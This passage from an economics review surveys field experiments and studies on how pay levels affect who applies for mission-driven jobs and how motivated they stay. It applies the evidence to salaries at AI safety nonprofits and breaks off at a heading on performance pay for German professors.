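The recruitment experiment took place in 315 other villages, where BRAC had just set up microfinance groups with about 15 literate women present in each. Before they knew about the job, the women answered questions about their past and their priorities. Each group then saw one of the three leaflets, and each woman stated privately whether she wanted to apply. Deserranno therefore had data on everyone who could have applied, including those who chose not to.

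The average number of applicants rose from 2.2 with the low-pay leaflet to 2.6 with the medium and 3.0 with the high. But compared with the low-pay leaflet, the high-pay one made women who had volunteered in the health sector 36% less likely to apply, and women who had never volunteered about three times as likely to apply. Applicants' education and current income did not change, so higher advertised earnings did not bring BRAC better qualified applicants.

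BRAC's officers then chose a promoter from each group's applicants, giving priority to educated women who valued the job's effect on the community. At the start of training, each of the 301 recruits received 3,500 shillings and could privately donate some of it to a charity that gives out bednets. Even after this selection, recruits from the high-pay groups donated 55% less than those from the low-pay groups and were 32% less likely to have volunteered in the health sector.

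#### Who stayed and how well they worked

Over two years, 27% of the promoters left. Compared with the low-pay groups, the rate was 14 percentage points higher in the high-pay groups and 8 points higher in the medium-pay groups. Part of the reason may be that recruits who had expected more money were more disappointed. When Deserranno adjusts for recruits' donations and past volunteering, the differences shrink by about 40% and are no longer statistically significant. She takes this as evidence that much of the effect comes from who was recruited. But the leaflets also affected those traits, so the adjustment cannot cleanly separate the effect of who was recruited from the effect of disappointment.

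Promoters from the high-pay groups visited fewer households and made fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers. Their profits from sales were about the same. Supervisors' scores were 9% lower for the high-pay groups and 12% lower for the medium-pay groups than for the low-pay groups. These comparisons count a promoter who has left as doing no work. Among promoters still active when BRAC's monthly records began, the high-pay groups mostly performed worse too, but the differences were generally too small to rule out chance.

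A household survey found a clearer difference in which households active promoters visited. BRAC asked promoters to give priority to households with pregnant women or new mothers, who are harder to find and take longer to see. In low-pay villages, a promoter was 11 percentage points more likely to have visited these households than others. In high-pay villages, promoters gave them no priority. BRAC closely monitored the number of visits but could not easily monitor whom promoters chose to visit, so that choice depended more on their own motivation.

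Higher advertised earnings helped BRAC fill posts. When Deserranno includes villages where nobody took the job, counting them as receiving no services, the high-pay groups still do worse, but the difference is no longer statistically significant. An employer that badly needs staff may be better off with a less committed promoter than with an unfilled post.

Ordinary selection by pay also seems to have played a part, because the medium-pay results are difficult to explain by the signal alone. The medium-pay leaflet did not make the job look less useful, but its recruits were also more likely to donate nothing and more likely to leave. Deserranno finds that it attracted less committed women without putting off committed ones, and that BRAC's choices among applicants then slightly widened the gap.

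### Career prospects and hiring on talent in Zambia

In 2010 Zambia's government created a civil service job, the community health assistant, and planned to place two assistants in each of 167 rural communities. The assistants would replace informal health workers, often volunteers, who worked for churches and charities. Officials hoped the prospect of promotion would attract skilled people but feared it would deter people who wanted to serve their community.

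Ashraf and colleagues tested this with two posters, each used in half of the country's 48 participating districts. One offered the chance to "gain skills and boost your career" and listed senior posts that readers might later reach. The other had the line "Want to serve your community?" and offered skills that would help family and neighbours. Neither poster mentioned pay, which the government had not yet decided. The experiment therefore tested career rewards, and its results apply to salaries only if the two attract similar people.

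#### How the experiment isolates selection

Ashraf and colleagues wanted to measure only the selection effect of better career prospects, not any extra effort people make to win promotion. All recruits therefore trained together for a year and received the same information about promotion, whichever poster they had seen, so both groups faced the same incentives by the time they started work.

To check that this had worked, the researchers asked recruits to divide 50 beans among cards describing the benefits of the job. Before training, those who had seen the career poster put 38% more weight on career opportunities than the other group did. After training, the two groups' answers no longer differed significantly.

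People who had signed up to serve their community may have been disheartened to find themselves in a career post, although only 4% of them left during training and the gap in household visits between the two groups hardly changed over 18 months. Ashraf and colleagues accept that a lasting loss of motivation could explain some of the gap if it did not also make people quit.

#### Why the recruits were just as prosocial

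The career poster attracted applicants with better exam results and more science qualifications than the other poster did. A quarter of them hoped to reach a higher post within five to ten years, compared with 19% of the other group. Their average prosociality score was lower (2.34 compared with 2.51), but the difference was not statistically significant. The score reflected both whether applicants saw themselves living in the community in five to ten years and how closely they identified with it, which they showed by choosing between pictures of overlapping circles.

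Among applicants with the best exam results, the two groups had similar prosociality scores. The gap appeared among lower-ranked applicants. This fits the study's framework, in which the most able applicants have the most to give up. But the estimates for each rank are imprecise, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Local panels of five people then interviewed nearly five applicants for each post and chose among them. An applicant who did not stand out in any respect had about a 9% chance of selection. Having one of the top three exam results raised that chance by 15 to 19 percentage points, while being among the most prosocial raised it by only 3 to 7 points.

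The researchers simulated what would have happened if the panels had picked at random. The typical prosociality score would have been 2.46 among recruits from the career poster and 2.54 among the others. The people the panels actually chose averaged 2.55 in both groups. Hiring mostly on talent removed this small difference and kept the gain in ability, since the career recruits still had better exam results.

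#### How the recruits performed

Over 18 months, recruits from the community poster made an average of 319 household visits each. Those from the career poster made 94 more, an increase of 29%. Their visits lasted as long, reached as many women and children per household, and included more follow-ups. Both groups reported working similar hours, so the career poster's recruits seem to have used their time more efficiently, perhaps by arranging visits in advance.

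The families they served also benefited. In districts that had used the career poster, 30% more women gave birth at health centres, and children were more likely to be up to date with their vaccinations. The share of young children who were underweight was 5.3 percentage points (25%) lower than the 21% in the other districts. This last result is less certain than the effect on visits. It comes from 582 children, and if the posters had no effect, a difference this large would still occur 6% to 11% of the time, depending on the test.

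The traits the researchers measured, such as exam results, explain only 44% of the gap in visits, and the rest came from unmeasured qualities. An employer that kept the community poster and tested its applicants more thoroughly might therefore have missed much of the gain, because some of the best people would not have applied.

### Why the results differ

Deserranno suggests that pay acted as a signal in Uganda because BRAC and the job were both new to the villages. In Mexico and Zambia, the employer was the government, which people already knew, and the work did not combine service with sales. Newness cannot be the whole explanation, because the Mexican programme and the Zambian job were new too. The Zambian posters also affected how people saw the job. Before training, recruits from the career poster put less weight on serving the community, partly because they had a fixed number of beans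 to allocate and giving more to career prospects left fewer for everything else.

I think it matters more whether applicants can infer something about the work from the pay. Ugandan promoters earned money only by selling goods, so applicants could reasonably infer from high earnings that the job involved more selling. Mexican agents earned a fixed salary, and an extra 1,250 pesos revealed little about their daily work. This would explain why higher rewards drove committed people away in Uganda but apparently not in Mexico.

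#### Hiring on talent

How employers selected candidates helps explain why the results differed between Uganda and Zambia. The Zambian panels had several candidates for each post, with widely varying exam results. BRAC's officers in Uganda usually had two or three, who differed little in education. Higher advertised earnings therefore could not attract many women of higher ability, and officers could not choose committed women who had not applied.

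But selection cannot explain the Mexican result, because the programme chose at random among applicants who met a minimum score on the reasoning test. Its recruits should therefore have resembled the eligible applicants, and if the higher salary had attracted many careerists, the programme would have hired them.

#### The level of pay

The level of pay could matter too. In Mexico, the lower salary was at about the 65th percentile of local wages and the higher one at about the 80th. Applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos in their previous jobs, which falls between the two salaries. The higher salary matched or exceeded what many of them had earned before, and the simplest model predicts that unmotivated people will apply under those conditions. But applicants' average PSM score did not fall, which supports the view that ability and motivation went together in these regions.

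We cannot tell what a still higher salary would have done. Dal Bó and colleagues say a trade-off might appear at other salaries or in other kinds of job. Comparing the experiments does not help much, since one did not vary pay and another varied only what people expected to earn.

#### The measure of motivation

The experiments disagree less when they are compared on similar measures. The usually quoted Mexican result comes from a questionnaire, while the Ugandan results come from past volunteering and real donations. In Mexico, the higher salary reduced the share of applicants who had done charity work, which is closer to the Ugandan findings. Applicants at the higher-salary sites may have had less free time, because about 16% of them already had a job, compared with 10% at the other sites, but this difference could explain only a small part of the fall.

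The match is only partial because volunteering in general did not fall in Mexico. Charity work may also be a poor measure of how much someone wants to be a government agent, whereas volunteering in health is close to a health promoter's work.

The Zambian measure has a different weakness because it partly reflects ambition. An applicant who hopes to become a doctor may expect to leave her village even if she cares a lot about its health. Asking whether she will stay could therefore make the career group look less prosocial than it was.

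I find the evidence that better rewards attract abler people stronger than the evidence that they attract more or less motivated ones. Better rewards attracted clearly abler people in both Mexico and Zambia. The clearest loss of commitment was in Uganda, where the advertised earnings also changed what people thought the job was.

### Researchers with much better offers elsewhere

Few of the people in these experiments were giving up a good job. Only 14% of the Mexican applicants were working when they applied. In Zambia, just over half of the people with the required qualifications were out of work or in unpaid work. Some Mexican applicants had once earned more than 20,000 pesos a month, four times the higher salary advertised, but most applicants were unemployed and, unlike an AI researcher with an offer from a frontier lab, could not simply choose to earn that much again.

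A moderate raise at a safety organization would still leave her giving up a lot of pay, so it is probably safer than the Ugandan results suggest. We can learn much less from the experiments about matching the lab's offer, because none of them included people whose only reason to turn down such a large raise was their commitment.

There is some evidence on better-educated workers, but it is mixed. Dal Bó and colleagues cite Krueger (1988), who found that US federal jobs attracted more and better applicants when federal pay was higher relative to private pay. Deserranno cites Barfort and colleagues (2015), who concluded that higher public sector pay in Denmark would attract candidates who were less honest and less motivated by public service.

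#### Whether safety organizations can hire on talent

The Zambian solution works only if the employer can recognize the ablest applicants, and the panels there had national exam results in relevant subjects. Hiring managers in AI safety can read a candidate's papers and code or set a work trial, but these are less reliable guides to whether she will choose good research questions. The more often they misjudge ability, the more their hires will resemble the average applicant, the one most likely to be less committed when rewards improve.

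Employers may also choose to put less weight on commitment. *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents* (Leal, 2025) simulated a job market in which participants acting as managers ranked workers using information about their ability and prosocial behaviour. On average, managers valued ability more than prosocial behaviour, especially managers in science and technology fields. In the Zambian framework, this preference does little harm unless pay is so high that the ablest applicants give up nothing by taking the job.

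#### Work that nobody can easily check

The Ugandan household survey is the most relevant to the worry that researchers will drift towards the wrong questions. The less committed promoters sold as much as the others but did not prioritise the mothers who most needed visits. A safety researcher could similarly publish plenty of papers while avoiding slow or unglamorous problems. However, Ashraf and colleagues looked for similar neglect among Zambia's career recruits and did not find it. Those recruits spent as much of their visiting time on tasks such as counselling as the others did.

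Ambitious people may also have suited the Zambian job better than they would suit a safety nonprofit. Promotion there meant training to become a nurse or a doctor in the same health service, and by 2019 only 5 of the original 307 recruits had applied for that training. An ambitious researcher can leave for a frontier lab much more easily, and the nonprofit may then lose her work and what it spent on training her.

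#### Salary as a signal about a safety organization

A high salary probably has less effect on how candidates see a well-known research group, because they can read its work and talk to its staff. A new nonprofit with few publications is in a position more like BRAC's. Very high pay might lead candidates to suspect that it does commercial work or cares more about prestige than about reducing risk. Stating its mission might not be enough to reassure them, since all three Ugandan leaflets explained how promoters help their communities.

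A high salary could also signal something good about the organization, because a researcher who sees a very low one may conclude that the nonprofit is short of money or does not take research seriously. In the Ugandan experiment, high earnings came from the less useful part of the job, which is rarely true of research posts.

#### Effects on later hiring

The Ugandan and Zambian experiments measured recruits' work for two years at most. Those recruits worked in villages and did not choose their colleagues, so the results cannot show whether a few less committed hires gradually change whom an organization recruits. Leal's simulated market suggests that they could, because highly prosocial managers put more value on prosocial behaviour in workers, and some valued it above ability. If hiring managers at a safety organization behave the same way, a change in who gets senior jobs would affect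 how much weight interviewers later give to commitment.

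## Experiments on how pay affects people in the job

The experiments in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia mainly tested how the rewards offered affect who applies. But an organization that raises its starting salaries usually has to pay its current staff more too. A raise cannot change who those people are, but it could crowd out their motivation.

The effect of extra pay depends largely on its form. A bonus rewards particular acts or results, such as finishing a project, while a fixed salary is paid regardless. Most research on crowding out concerns bonuses and similar rewards, so its findings may not apply to a safety organization that pays high salaries.

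### How a reward could weaken motivation

Bandiera (2016) cites two papers on crowding out, from 2003 and 2006, by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. The 2003 paper is about what workers infer from being offered a reward. Suppose a manager offers a new researcher $5,000 to finish a project by June, and the manager knows more about the project than she does. The researcher may reason that nobody pays extra for work that people enjoy, so the project must be tedious. Or she may conclude that the manager doubts she would finish it otherwise. Either way, the project interests her less. She may still work harder while the bonus lasts, but once it ends she has less reason to continue than if the manager had never offered it.

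The 2006 paper is about reputation, including a person's opinion of herself. Suppose 20 people in a large research group work unpaid at weekends, and all of them are devoted to the cause. Their colleagues assume that anyone who comes in on a Saturday is devoted. The group then starts paying $500 a month for weekend work, and 30 people who only want the money join them. Now only 40% of the weekend workers are devoted, and colleagues cannot tell which.

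If being seen as certainly devoted is worth $1,000 a month to one of the original 20, being seen as 40% likely to be devoted is worth only $400. With the $500 payment she gets $900, which is less than the original $1,000, so she has less reason to come in. A $700 payment that attracted the same mix of people would bring her total to $1,100 and give her more reason to come in, so in this example a small payment does more harm than a large one.

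A higher salary would affect the same researcher differently because it does not depend on any one task. She can infer little from it about whether a task is dull or whether her manager trusts her. She still gets no extra pay for working at weekends, so doing it still looks generous. But a high salary can make taking the job no longer look like a sacrifice.

Crowding out does not necessarily make people work less. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021), in *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*, use a model of teachers that helps to show why. In a simplified version, a teacher chooses her effort, e, to maximize

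be + τe − e²

Here b is the bonus for each unit of effort, τ (tau) is the value she places on the work itself, and e² is how much she dislikes exerting effort e. Her best choice is e = (τ + b)/2. If τ is 0.6 and there is no bonus, her effort is 0.3. A bonus of 0.4 raises it to 0.5 if her motivation stays the same. If the bonus also halves her motivation to 0.3, her effort is 0.35, still above 0.3. Her effort falls below 0.3 only if her motivation drops by more than 0.4, the size of the bonus. But if the employer later withdraws the bonus and her motivation stays at 0.3, her effort falls to 0.15.

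A fixed salary gives the worker no direct reason to work harder, because she receives it however hard she works, so it doesn't appear in the model's formula for effort. If a higher salary did reduce her motivation, nothing in the model would offset the loss.

### What psychologists found when the rewards stopped

Psychologists have tested crowding out in well over 100 experiments. In a typical one, people work on an interesting puzzle, and the experimenter pays half of them for it. The experimenter then leaves everyone alone with the puzzle for a few minutes and records who keeps working on it without pay.

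Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled the results of 128 such experiments in a meta-analysis. Rewards for doing a task, completing it or doing it well reduced the time people later chose to spend on it by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations. Praise increased that time by about a third of a standard deviation. Rewards had no clear effect when they were unexpected or when people received them whether or not they did the task.

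Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) pooled much of the same research and disagreed. They concluded that rewards do not generally harm motivation and that rewards increase interest in tasks people find boring. They found harm when the task was interesting and people expected a tangible reward that was only loosely related to how well they did, but not when the reward closely followed the quality of the work.

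The two sides disagree about how common crowding out is, but both find it when people expect certain tangible rewards for interesting work. Research is interesting work, so organizations have reason to be careful about paying researchers bonuses.

The experiments are a poor guide to salaries for two reasons. They measure what people do after a reward has stopped, whereas an employee expects to keep being paid. They also last minutes or hours, which is too short for someone to get used to a level of pay. The reward most like a salary is one that people receive whatever they do. Deci and colleagues found no clear harm from such rewards, but few of the experiments tested them.

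### Performance pay for teachers in Rwanda

Leaver and colleagues tested performance pay when the Rwandan government was hiring primary school teachers for 2016. Many of these teachers gave up higher pay to teach, since recent graduates of the same training colleges earned about 30% more in other salaried jobs.

The researchers compared two contracts that each added a payment to the normal salary. The performance contract paid 100,000 Rwandan francs (about $136, or 15% of a year's salary) to the top fifth of upper-primary teachers in each district. The fixed contract paid every teacher 20,000 francs. The average payment was the same under both contracts, so any difference in results came from how the money was distributed.

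Half of a teacher's performance score came from how well her pupils did compared with pupils of similar ability. The other half came from her attendance, lesson plans and classroom teaching, which inspectors checked on surprise visits.

#### Separating recruitment from effort

Leaver and colleagues randomized twice to measure the effects on recruitment and effort separately. They first chose at random which contract to advertise in each of 18 job markets, defined by district and subject. They advertised performance pay in seven markets, fixed pay in seven and a mixture in four.

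Once the recruits had started work, the researchers chose again at random which contract each of the 164 schools would use. Some teachers who had applied for fixed pay now had performance contracts, and vice versa. Every recruit could also earn 80,000 francs for staying until the end of the year, so that nobody would lose from the switch. No recruit turned down the new contract.

The researchers could measure the effect of recruitment by comparing teachers who had answered different adverts but worked under the same contract. They could measure the effect on effort by comparing teachers who had answered the same advert but worked under different contracts. The table shows both effects on pupils' test scores, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

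| Effect of performance pay | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | −0.03 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.16) | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.08) |
| Effort | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.15) | 0.16 (0.04 to 0.28) | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.21) |

#### Teachers who cared more about money

Soon after starting, each recruit received 2,000 francs and could spend any of it on notebooks and pens for pupils at her school. Those who had answered the performance-pay adverts gave away a share about 10 percentage points smaller than those who had answered the fixed-pay adverts. This gap is large, given that recruits typically gave away about a quarter of the money.

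The performance-pay adverts did not attract noticeably more or less skilled people. Applicants' college exam scores were almost identical under both adverts. Recruits from the performance-pay adverts scored 0.18 standard deviations lower on a test of marking pupils' answers, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

These recruits gave away less but taught their pupils about as much as the others did, even in schools with the fixed contract, where they could not earn the performance bonus. Leaver and colleagues add the two second-year effects and report a total gain of 0.20 standard deviations. The 0.04 from recruitment could well be zero, so it is safer to conclude that the more money-oriented recruits were no worse at teaching.

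In laboratory experiments in Indonesia, Banuri and Keefer (2016) found that prosocial people put more effort into tasks that benefited others, and that higher pay attracted less prosocial people. This gives some reason to expect that higher pay would lead to less effort in jobs that serve others. The Rwandan adverts also attracted less generous people, but their pupils did no worse. In a real school, skill, habit and supervision also affect how well someone teaches, so a modest difference in generosity may not matter much.

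#### Whether the bonus reduced motivation

Performance pay raised the recruits' attendance by 8 percentage points, although attendance was already close to 90% without the bonus. Inspectors also rated their teaching 0.10 points higher on a four-point scale, but the recruits may have taught better only while someone was watching. Their lesson planning did not improve.

Disappointment does not seem to have distorted the results. Teachers who had applied for fixed pay responded to the performance contract at least as well as those who had applied for performance pay. Under either contract, about 80% of recruits were still in their posts at the start of the second year. In an earlier draft, Leaver and colleagues report that 78% of more than 1,300 teachers liked the idea of bonuses based on objective measures of performance, and 12% disliked it.

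Recruits played the donation game again at the end of the study, which provides the most direct evidence on crowding out. Among those who had stayed, recruits with performance contracts gave away 4 percentage points less than those with fixed pay, after adjusting for what each had given at the start. If the contracts had no effect, a gap this large would arise about 6% of the time. The bonus may have weakened their motivation a little, even though their pupils learned more. In the model's terms, τ may have fallen by less than b added. The study covers only the two years when the bonuses were on offer, so it provides no evidence on whether these teachers would have worked less after the bonuses ended.

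### Bonuses and recognition in other jobs

In *A Field Experiment on Incentives for Prosocial Tasks*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack randomly assigned people who sold products for a public health organization to four groups. One group had an ordinary volunteer contract, one received small financial rewards, one received large financial rewards, and one received non-financial rewards. The non-financial rewards increased effort more than money did, partly by appealing to people's motivation for the cause and partly by letting them compare themselves with others. The financial rewards had little or no effect on effort, but the researchers found no sign that money crowded out motivation.

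In Sierra Leone, money and recognition worked about equally well. Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, in *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, studied village animal health workers, who treat livestock and report signs of disease. The government set up this animal health work after the Ebola epidemic. In some villages, it paid workers according to how they ranked against others. In some villages, it held two public meetings, about a year apart, where residents learned how well their worker was doing and could praise or criticize her.

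Voors and colleagues measured performance with an index that combined the number and detail of workers' disease reports with how easy the workers were to find. Performance pay raised the index by 0.06 and public monitoring raised it by 0.05, each about 0.3 standard deviations. The reports also became more accurate, so workers were not just filling in more forms. Combining pay and monitoring may have raised the index by slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell. According to the reputation argument, paying someone could make her neighbours less inclined to praise her, but these data cannot confirm it.

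The study also compared workers chosen by their village with workers chosen by the state and local chiefs, and found no difference in performance. This comparison does not test whether pay attracts better people, because the researchers did not vary the pay on offer at that stage.

*Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets* (Guiteras and Jack, 2014) tested how pay affects both recruitment and effort among casual labourers in rural Malawi, who were paid a fixed amount per unit produced. The researchers found the lowest rate each person would accept, then set the actual rate at random. They could therefore measure the effect of pay on effort by comparing the output of people who had the same minimum but received different rates. Differences in output between people who received the same rate but had different minimums show whether a higher rate would attract more or less productive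 workers.

Higher rates increased output but did not attract more productive workers. Among men, the average worker recruited at higher rates was less productive. Guiteras and Jack attribute this to flaws in the local labour market, which seem to prevent productive people from having better alternatives, as they normally would. AI researchers work in a much more competitive market, so the recruitment finding probably does not apply to them.

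### Doubling teachers' salaries in Indonesia

None of these experiments tested a large increase in fixed pay. The best evidence on the effects of such an increase comes from Indonesia, which permanently doubled the base salaries of eligible teachers. The raise moved them from the middle of the salary range for college graduates to about the 90th percentile. Teachers officially had to pass a certification process first, but in practice the policy was mostly a pay raise.

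The government could not afford to pay everyone at once, so it admitted teachers to the certification process gradually over ten years. De Ree, Muralidharan and colleagues (2018), in *Double for nothing*, used this queue to run an experiment in 360 schools. In 120 randomly chosen schools, every eligible teacher could enter the process immediately, while teachers in the other 240 waited their turn. After two years, among teachers who had been eligible but uncertified at the start, 72% in the first group of schools were receiving the extra money, compared with 18% in the second.

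The money improved teachers' lives. After two years, 77% of these teachers in the schools with early access were satisfied with their income, compared with 60% in the other schools. Fewer had financial problems (35% versus 48%) or a second job (25% versus 31%).

But their pupils learned no more than other pupils. The difference in test scores was −0.005 standard deviations after two years and 0.010 after three, and the data rule out gains of more than 0.04 and 0.06 respectively. The teachers did no better on tests of their own subject knowledge, and their self-reported absences did not change consistently.

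De Ree and colleagues present this result as disappointing for people who expected gratitude or lower stress to make teachers work harder. It is also fairly reassuring for people who fear that high pay weakens commitment. By the same margin of error, the data rule out an average loss of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in the schools with early access. The loss from an individual raise could be somewhat larger, because some teachers in the early-access schools had not received one and some in the other schools had.

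The experiment may also have missed some kinds of crowding out. All the teachers knew about the reform, and those in the comparison schools expected the same raise a few years later. If the prospect of high pay changed how teachers saw their job, it would have done so in both groups, and comparing them would not show the effect. Test scores may not capture the extra care that a committed teacher gives, such as time with an unhappy child.

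#### What the raise could not show about recruits

The results don't show whether a higher salary attracts better teachers. The experiment followed people who already had the job, and Indonesian teachers rarely quit even before the raise. De Ree and colleagues accept that higher pay could improve the workforce as new people join, and cite the Mexican experiment as a reason to expect this.

They doubt that attracting better recruits would justify the cost. Indonesia spent over 5% of its national budget on the policy, mostly on teachers it already employed, and new recruits would replace them only slowly. A young safety organization that expects to double its staff in two years differs because new hires would soon make up half of it.

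Pay cuts may affect people's work more than raises do. De Ree and colleagues cite Mas (2006), who found that police in New Jersey performed worse when arbitrators gave them a smaller raise than their union had asked for. One explanation is that people compare their pay with what they expected, and do worse work if it is lower but no better work if it is higher.

### Which kinds of pay put motivation at risk

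Bonuses for specific outputs are the riskiest kind of pay for a research organization, although the Rwandan and Sierra Leonean bonuses worked well. In those jobs the employer could test pupils, watch lessons or check reports of sick animals. A research organization has no measure as good as these, so it might reward the number of papers instead. That bonus would be an expected, tangible reward for interesting work, only loosely related to quality, and even Cameron, Banko and Pierce found that such rewards reduce motivation. It could also lead researchers to write more papers on easier questions, which would be harmful even if they cared about the mission as much as ever.

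None of these experiments found similar harm from a generous fixed salary. The theory gives less reason to expect it, and the Indonesian teachers taught as well as before after one of the largest raises researchers have studied. For current staff, the more realistic worry is that a raise will cost a lot and change nothing about their work. An organization may still think a raise is worth paying to keep people who have outside offers, but the Indonesian experiment couldn't test this because hardly any of the teachers were leaving.

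The evidence is weakest for the people critics worry about most. Indonesia's teachers were a broad public workforce with secure and desirable jobs. A researcher who turned down a job at a lab to join a nonprofit may see that sacrifice as part of who she is, and none of these experiments doubled the salary of someone like her. A raise that large might make her feel freer to concentrate on her work, or it might make her less committed to it. The small fall in donations among Rwandan teachers suggests that motivation can change within two years, but those teachers were competing for a bonus, not receiving a higher salary.

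Many salaries are only partly fixed. If a manager bases next year's raise on this year's publications, the salary works much like a bonus and carries the same risks. Equity at a frontier lab is different because its value depends more on the whole company than on any one researcher's project.

An organization also has to be able to keep paying what it promises. If a nonprofit funds a raise from a two-year grant and later has to reverse the raise, the New Jersey result suggests that it could lose more from the cut than it gained from the raise.

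## Evidence on what scientists will give up or accept

Most of the health workers, teachers and community agents in the experiments had few good alternatives. Scientists with doctorates can often choose among universities, companies and public institutes, which differ in pay and in how freely scientists can pick questions and publish results. Economists have studied how much pay scientists give up for that freedom, which scientists do so, and how they respond when pay depends on their output.

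These scientists usually give up pay for the chance to do and publish science, which is different from mission motivation. A biologist might take a lower salary to be able to publish because she hopes her results will help patients, enjoys recognition, or expects publications to get her a better job later.

### Comparing job offers made to the same person

If scientists value publishing, a company that lets them publish should be able to pay them less. Comparing the salaries of scientists in different jobs can hide this discount, because more capable scientists tend to get offers that are better in every way. The hypothetical offers below illustrate this.

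| Scientist | Offer without publishing | Offer with publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Less able | $80,000 | $72,000 |
| More able | $120,000 | $108,000 |

Suppose the less able scientist takes the job without publishing at $80,000 and the more able one takes the job with publishing at $108,000. Comparing only these two salaries would suggest that publishing jobs pay 35% more, even though each scientist was offered 10% less for the publishing job than for the other one.

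Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided the problem by collecting several job offers made to each of a group of postdoctoral biologists. In simplified form, he estimated

ln(salary offered) = scientist's own baseline + β × (1 if the job allows publishing) + chance

The baseline captures whatever makes one scientist's offers better than another's, including how able employers think she is, so the discount, β, is estimated only from differences between offers to the same person. Stern found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid less, even when he left out academic jobs. This result depended critically on including the baselines. The study is usually quoted as finding that jobs that allow publishing pay about a quarter less.

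That figure comes from one field more than 20 years ago. The estimate relies on scientists with more than one job offer, so it describes people whom several employers wanted. They resemble AI researchers more than the Mexican applicants did, but they are less like the average biologist. The method also cannot account for every difference between jobs. If companies that allow publishing also offer shorter hours or better colleagues, scientists are accepting part of the pay discount in exchange for those benefits.

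### Which scientists accept a discount

An average discount does not show how much scientists differ. To measure this, Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept for each of a set of industrial research jobs that differed only in the chance to publish. If a scientist wanted $90,000 with publishing and $100,000 without, her price for giving up publishing was $10,000.

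The answers varied widely, and some scientists seemed to see publishing as a burden. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), a later and larger survey of over 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates, found that some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of money. But over a third of those most likely to look for industrial research jobs would give it up without extra pay.

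Because researchers differ in the pay cut they will accept, the salary an employer must offer depends on how many people it needs. Suppose 30 researchers would give up $200,000 a year to work on AI safety at a nonprofit, and another 70 would give up at most $50,000. If nonprofits have only 20 posts to fill, they can pay $200,000 less than what those researchers could earn elsewhere. If they have 50 posts and pay everyone equally, they can pay at most $50,000 less. As a field grows, the pay cut its first employees accepted may therefore become too large to fill all its jobs, even though nobody has become less committed.

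#### Abler scientists

Scientists who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top universities, wanted more extra pay than other scientists to give up publishing. They also wanted higher salaries than other scientists when publishing was allowed.

Suppose a typical scientist would take a job for no less than $90,000 if allowed to publish and $95,000 if not, while a very able scientist would require $110,000 and $130,000. The able scientist would give up $20,000 to publish, and the typical one only $5,000. Even so, a company that allows publishing and pays $100,000 would attract only the typical scientist.

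In the simple model of applying, this is the case where low pay keeps out the people the employer most wants. The survey is some of the best evidence that researchers fit this case, but it measured a taste for publishing rather than for a mission. It also relied on hypothetical salaries and on scientists' opinions of their own ability, which are an imperfect guide to their actual ability.

Companies that forbid publishing could save money by hiring scientists who don't care about publishing, but Sauermann and Roach warn that those scientists may be less able on average. A safety organization that keeps some results secret for security reasons might likewise lose able candidates, and a higher salary would only partly make up for the secrecy.

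#### Why they want to publish

Some of the reasons scientists gave for wanting to publish are close to mission motivation. In the 2014 survey, scientists who cared more about contributing to society or about recognition from their peers demanded more money to give up publishing, while those who cared more about money demanded less. Willingness to give up pay therefore reveals something about motivation, as the argument for moderate salaries assumes, but an employer cannot easily tell whether a scientist wants to help or to be recognized.

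In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach point out that a scientist who accepts lower pay because she values open science may go on accepting it. But one who publishes to improve her later prospects may demand more pay in a few years or leave. Since both look equally committed when they join, a safety organization that relies on low pay to find committed researchers could learn more from who stays after getting better offers than from who joins.

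### Whether the better-paid sector gets the abler scientists

Surveys of PhD students do not support the view that companies hire the ablest scientists and universities get the rest, as would happen if pay mattered most to scientists. They also do not support the common opposite belief that the ablest win the scarce professorships and the others settle for industry.

Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred academia, and cared more about salary, access to resources and work closer to practical use. So people who care about pay do tend to prefer the better-paid sector, but they also have other reasons for preferring it.

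Roach and Sauermann (2024) followed more than 3,000 STEM PhDs from graduate school into full-time work to separate the effects of preferences and ability. Their preliminary draft, *Academia or Industry?*, reports that the preferences people stated as students explained whether they went into industry or became tenure-track faculty, while ability did not. Among those who stayed in academia, ability strongly predicted who got a tenure-track post instead of a less secure one.

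Academia did not have to settle for less able faculty, which is mildly reassuring for other employers that pay less than industry. However, a tenure-track post offers security and status as well as freedom, and a small nonprofit can't offer the same.

Technology startups are perhaps a closer comparison. A press release from the business school ESMT Berlin (2023) describes another study by Roach and Sauermann, which used both job applications and job offers. They found that many people with doctorates were attracted to startups, so startups could choose the most talented applicants. Judged by the ranking of their PhD programmes, startup employees were more able on average than employees of established firms. They also appeared willing to accept less money to work in startups.

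A low-paying employer can thus hire very able people if enough of them want to work there and it has few posts to fill. Both conditions may hold for a well-known safety organization, but they are less likely to hold for a new one or for a field trying to hire hundreds of people. The ranking of a PhD programme is a crude measure of ability, and some people may accept a low salary at a startup because they hope its shares will make them rich.

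### What larger stipends did to applications

These studies compare jobs or preferences. There is less evidence on how the applicant pool changes when a research funder changes what it pays. *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering* (Freeman, Chang and Chiang, 2005) examines applications to the US National Science Foundation's graduate research fellowships over about 50 years. When the stipend was worth more relative to other earnings, more students applied and the winners had stronger academic records.

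The foundation limits the number of awards, so a larger pool lets it choose more carefully. This resembles the Zambian experiment, where good screening turned a more able pool into more able recruits. But the fellowship data don't measure motivation, so the extra applicants could have been more or less devoted to science than the rest. Because the comparison is across years, and the job market and the popularity of science also changed in that time, it is better evidence that students respond to money than of how strongly they respond.

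### Performance pay for German professors

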